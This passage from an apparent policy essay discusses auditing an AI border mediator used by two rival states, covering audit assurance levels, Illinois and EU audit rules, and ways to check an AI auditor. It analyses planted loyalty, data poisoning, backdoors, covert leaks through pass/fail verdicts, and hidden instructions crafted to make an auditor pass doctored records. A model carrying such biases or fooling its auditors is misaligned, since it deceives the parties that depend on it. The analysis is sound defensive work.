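| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the audit could still miss |
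|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Questions to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Collusion, or tampering with hardware or monitoring equipment |
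| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and dismantled hardware | Entirely new methods of cheating, and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best current practice. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They doubted that a very sceptical party would rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were high, and suggested AAL-4 for agreements between countries such as the United States and China. A and B are sceptical enough to need AAL-4 too.

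The mediator is much easier to audit than a large developer, which has many models, secret experiments and thousands of processors. The mediator is a single file produced by a two-hour training run. The states already have its weights, its data and an exact replay of the run, and they plan to dismantle some of the servers. An auditor could therefore collect most of the technical evidence for AAL-4 in weeks.

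An AAL-4 audit also includes surprise visits, interviews with staff and rewards for whistleblowers. These would be the best ways to learn whether somebody in A's foreign ministry had ordered doctored conversations, but A would probably refuse the visits and interviews. The states could still agree that a neutral country would offer a large reward and asylum to any official who exposed a plot. A guilty government would then have to worry that anyone involved might report it, although the money might also tempt someone to make a false accusation.

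Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is correct about the part it examined but misleading about the whole. An auditor who approved the mediator's weights without reading its system prompt would make this error. The auditor's report should therefore state the full fingerprint F and expire when F changes, just as Brundage and colleagues want an audit to expire once its assumptions no longer hold.

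### Audit in law and practice

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Developers covered by the audit duty must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the duty covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The act requires auditors to be competent and screened for conflicts of interest. California and New York also regulate these developers, but neither requires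 an independent audit.

Companies must publish a redacted summary of each audit. Legal commentators disagree about which version of the report the state receives. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency get the full report, while Hunton describes a summarised and redacted one. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the act, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

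According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. TechNet's objection would be even stronger for the mediator, since no professional body has a standard for a fair border proposal. A and B would have to give the auditor their own standards, such as the agreed ranges for the 40 invented disputes and the 1-point limit in the side-swap test.

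The duties that Hunton lists concern catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal management, and none includes testing a model for loyalty to a particular party. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape oversight, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm. A mediator that moved a line by two kilometres would be unlikely to qualify. The mediator would fall outside the audit duty in any case, because pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is nearly 90 times higher.

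The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified ones. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues' own audit plan covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms, which they say largely match the risks in the European, Californian and New York rules. Loyalty to a party is not on that list either, though an auditor who checks for poisoned data as part of information security might discover a planted loyalty.

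Outside these rules, evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts negotiated with each developer, and they may avoid harsh findings for fear of losing access to the next model. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards, the first of which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. METR has also placed a tester inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. Unlike an auditor with a fixed list, an embedded tester can discover which questions to ask. A and B could place one in the laboratory that trains the mediator.

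All eight founders of the forum are in the United States or Britain. If A were an ally of either country, B might reject them all. Data laws and export controls could also prevent a foreign auditor from seeing the files, so A and B would need to write exemptions into their agreement.

### Who audits the AI auditor

An AI auditor could read A's 500 secret records without retaining them afterward. The states would sign a plan that fixed the auditing model, its instructions, the question and the permitted answers. A would load the records into the sealed room, the model would read them, and an ordinary program would release only "pass" or "fail". If the records failed, A could supply further context inside the room and ask for a second reading. The states should log each appeal, because otherwise A could keep trying new explanations until the records passed. Brundage and colleagues mention that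 the software group OpenMined has tested protected evaluations of this general kind with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in real use.

However, somebody must have trained the auditor, and B has as much reason to suspect it as to suspect the mediator. If a second AI system checks the auditor, B will want to know who trained that one, and so on. A biased auditor might pass A's doctored records. It might also leak information, even though it can only answer pass or fail. If B had trained it to fail any records that mentioned a certain missile, B would learn about the missile from a failure, even if A might later get the result overturned on appeal.

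The states have to trust something, but they can reduce how much depends on that trust. The easiest step is to limit the number of yes-or-no questions, which caps how many of A's secrets a dishonest auditor can leak. The limit doesn't make the answers any more likely to be true.

Several auditors from different countries are harder to corrupt than one. Suppose each of five has an independent 10 per cent chance of secretly favouring A, and the program releases the majority verdict. The chance that at least three favour A is

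10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

This sum is weak because it assumes the five models are independent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that all five inherited the same bias from the web, the total rises to nearly 6 per cent. A majority vote also makes leaks harder, since one corrupt model can't change the verdict unless the others are evenly divided.

If a model's developer published its weights before A and B thought of using a mediator, nobody can have trained that model to recognise their files. The states could draw the auditors by lot from a list of such models after A has committed to its records. This would also limit A's chances to use copies of the auditors to work out which hidden instructions in the records would make them answer "pass". Older models would be less capable, though, and might still share the web's bias towards A.

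When the auditor fails a record, it can identify the passage for a human reader with permission to see it. A pass on all 500 records is harder to check because there is no particular passage to examine. The states can measure how much tampering the auditor misses by asking a third party to slip doctored records in among the real ones. If the auditor finds all 100 planted records, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on its miss rate for that kind of tampering. The result is only weak evidence about other kinds, and neither humans nor machines are likely to spot a preference that passes through innocent-looking text by subliminal learning.

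The states do not need an AI auditor for that problem. An ordinary program in the sealed room could train one version of the mediator with A's secret records and one without them, run the side-swap test on both, and release only whether the difference between the results stayed within the agreed limit. Engineers from both states could read every line of the program, and they would not have to worry about who had trained it, as they would with an AI auditor. The program would miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the test cases.

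Where the question does require a reader's judgement, the states could use an auditor small enough for them to train themselves, such as the largest Olmicro model. Repeating the auditor's pretraining would rule out secret changes to its weights, but not poisoned text in the public data. A model of this size could probably find A's map names or repeated favours to the upstream side, but it would miss a subtler slant. To detect that, B would have to trust either a larger model that it cannot retrain or a person allowed to read A's secrets.
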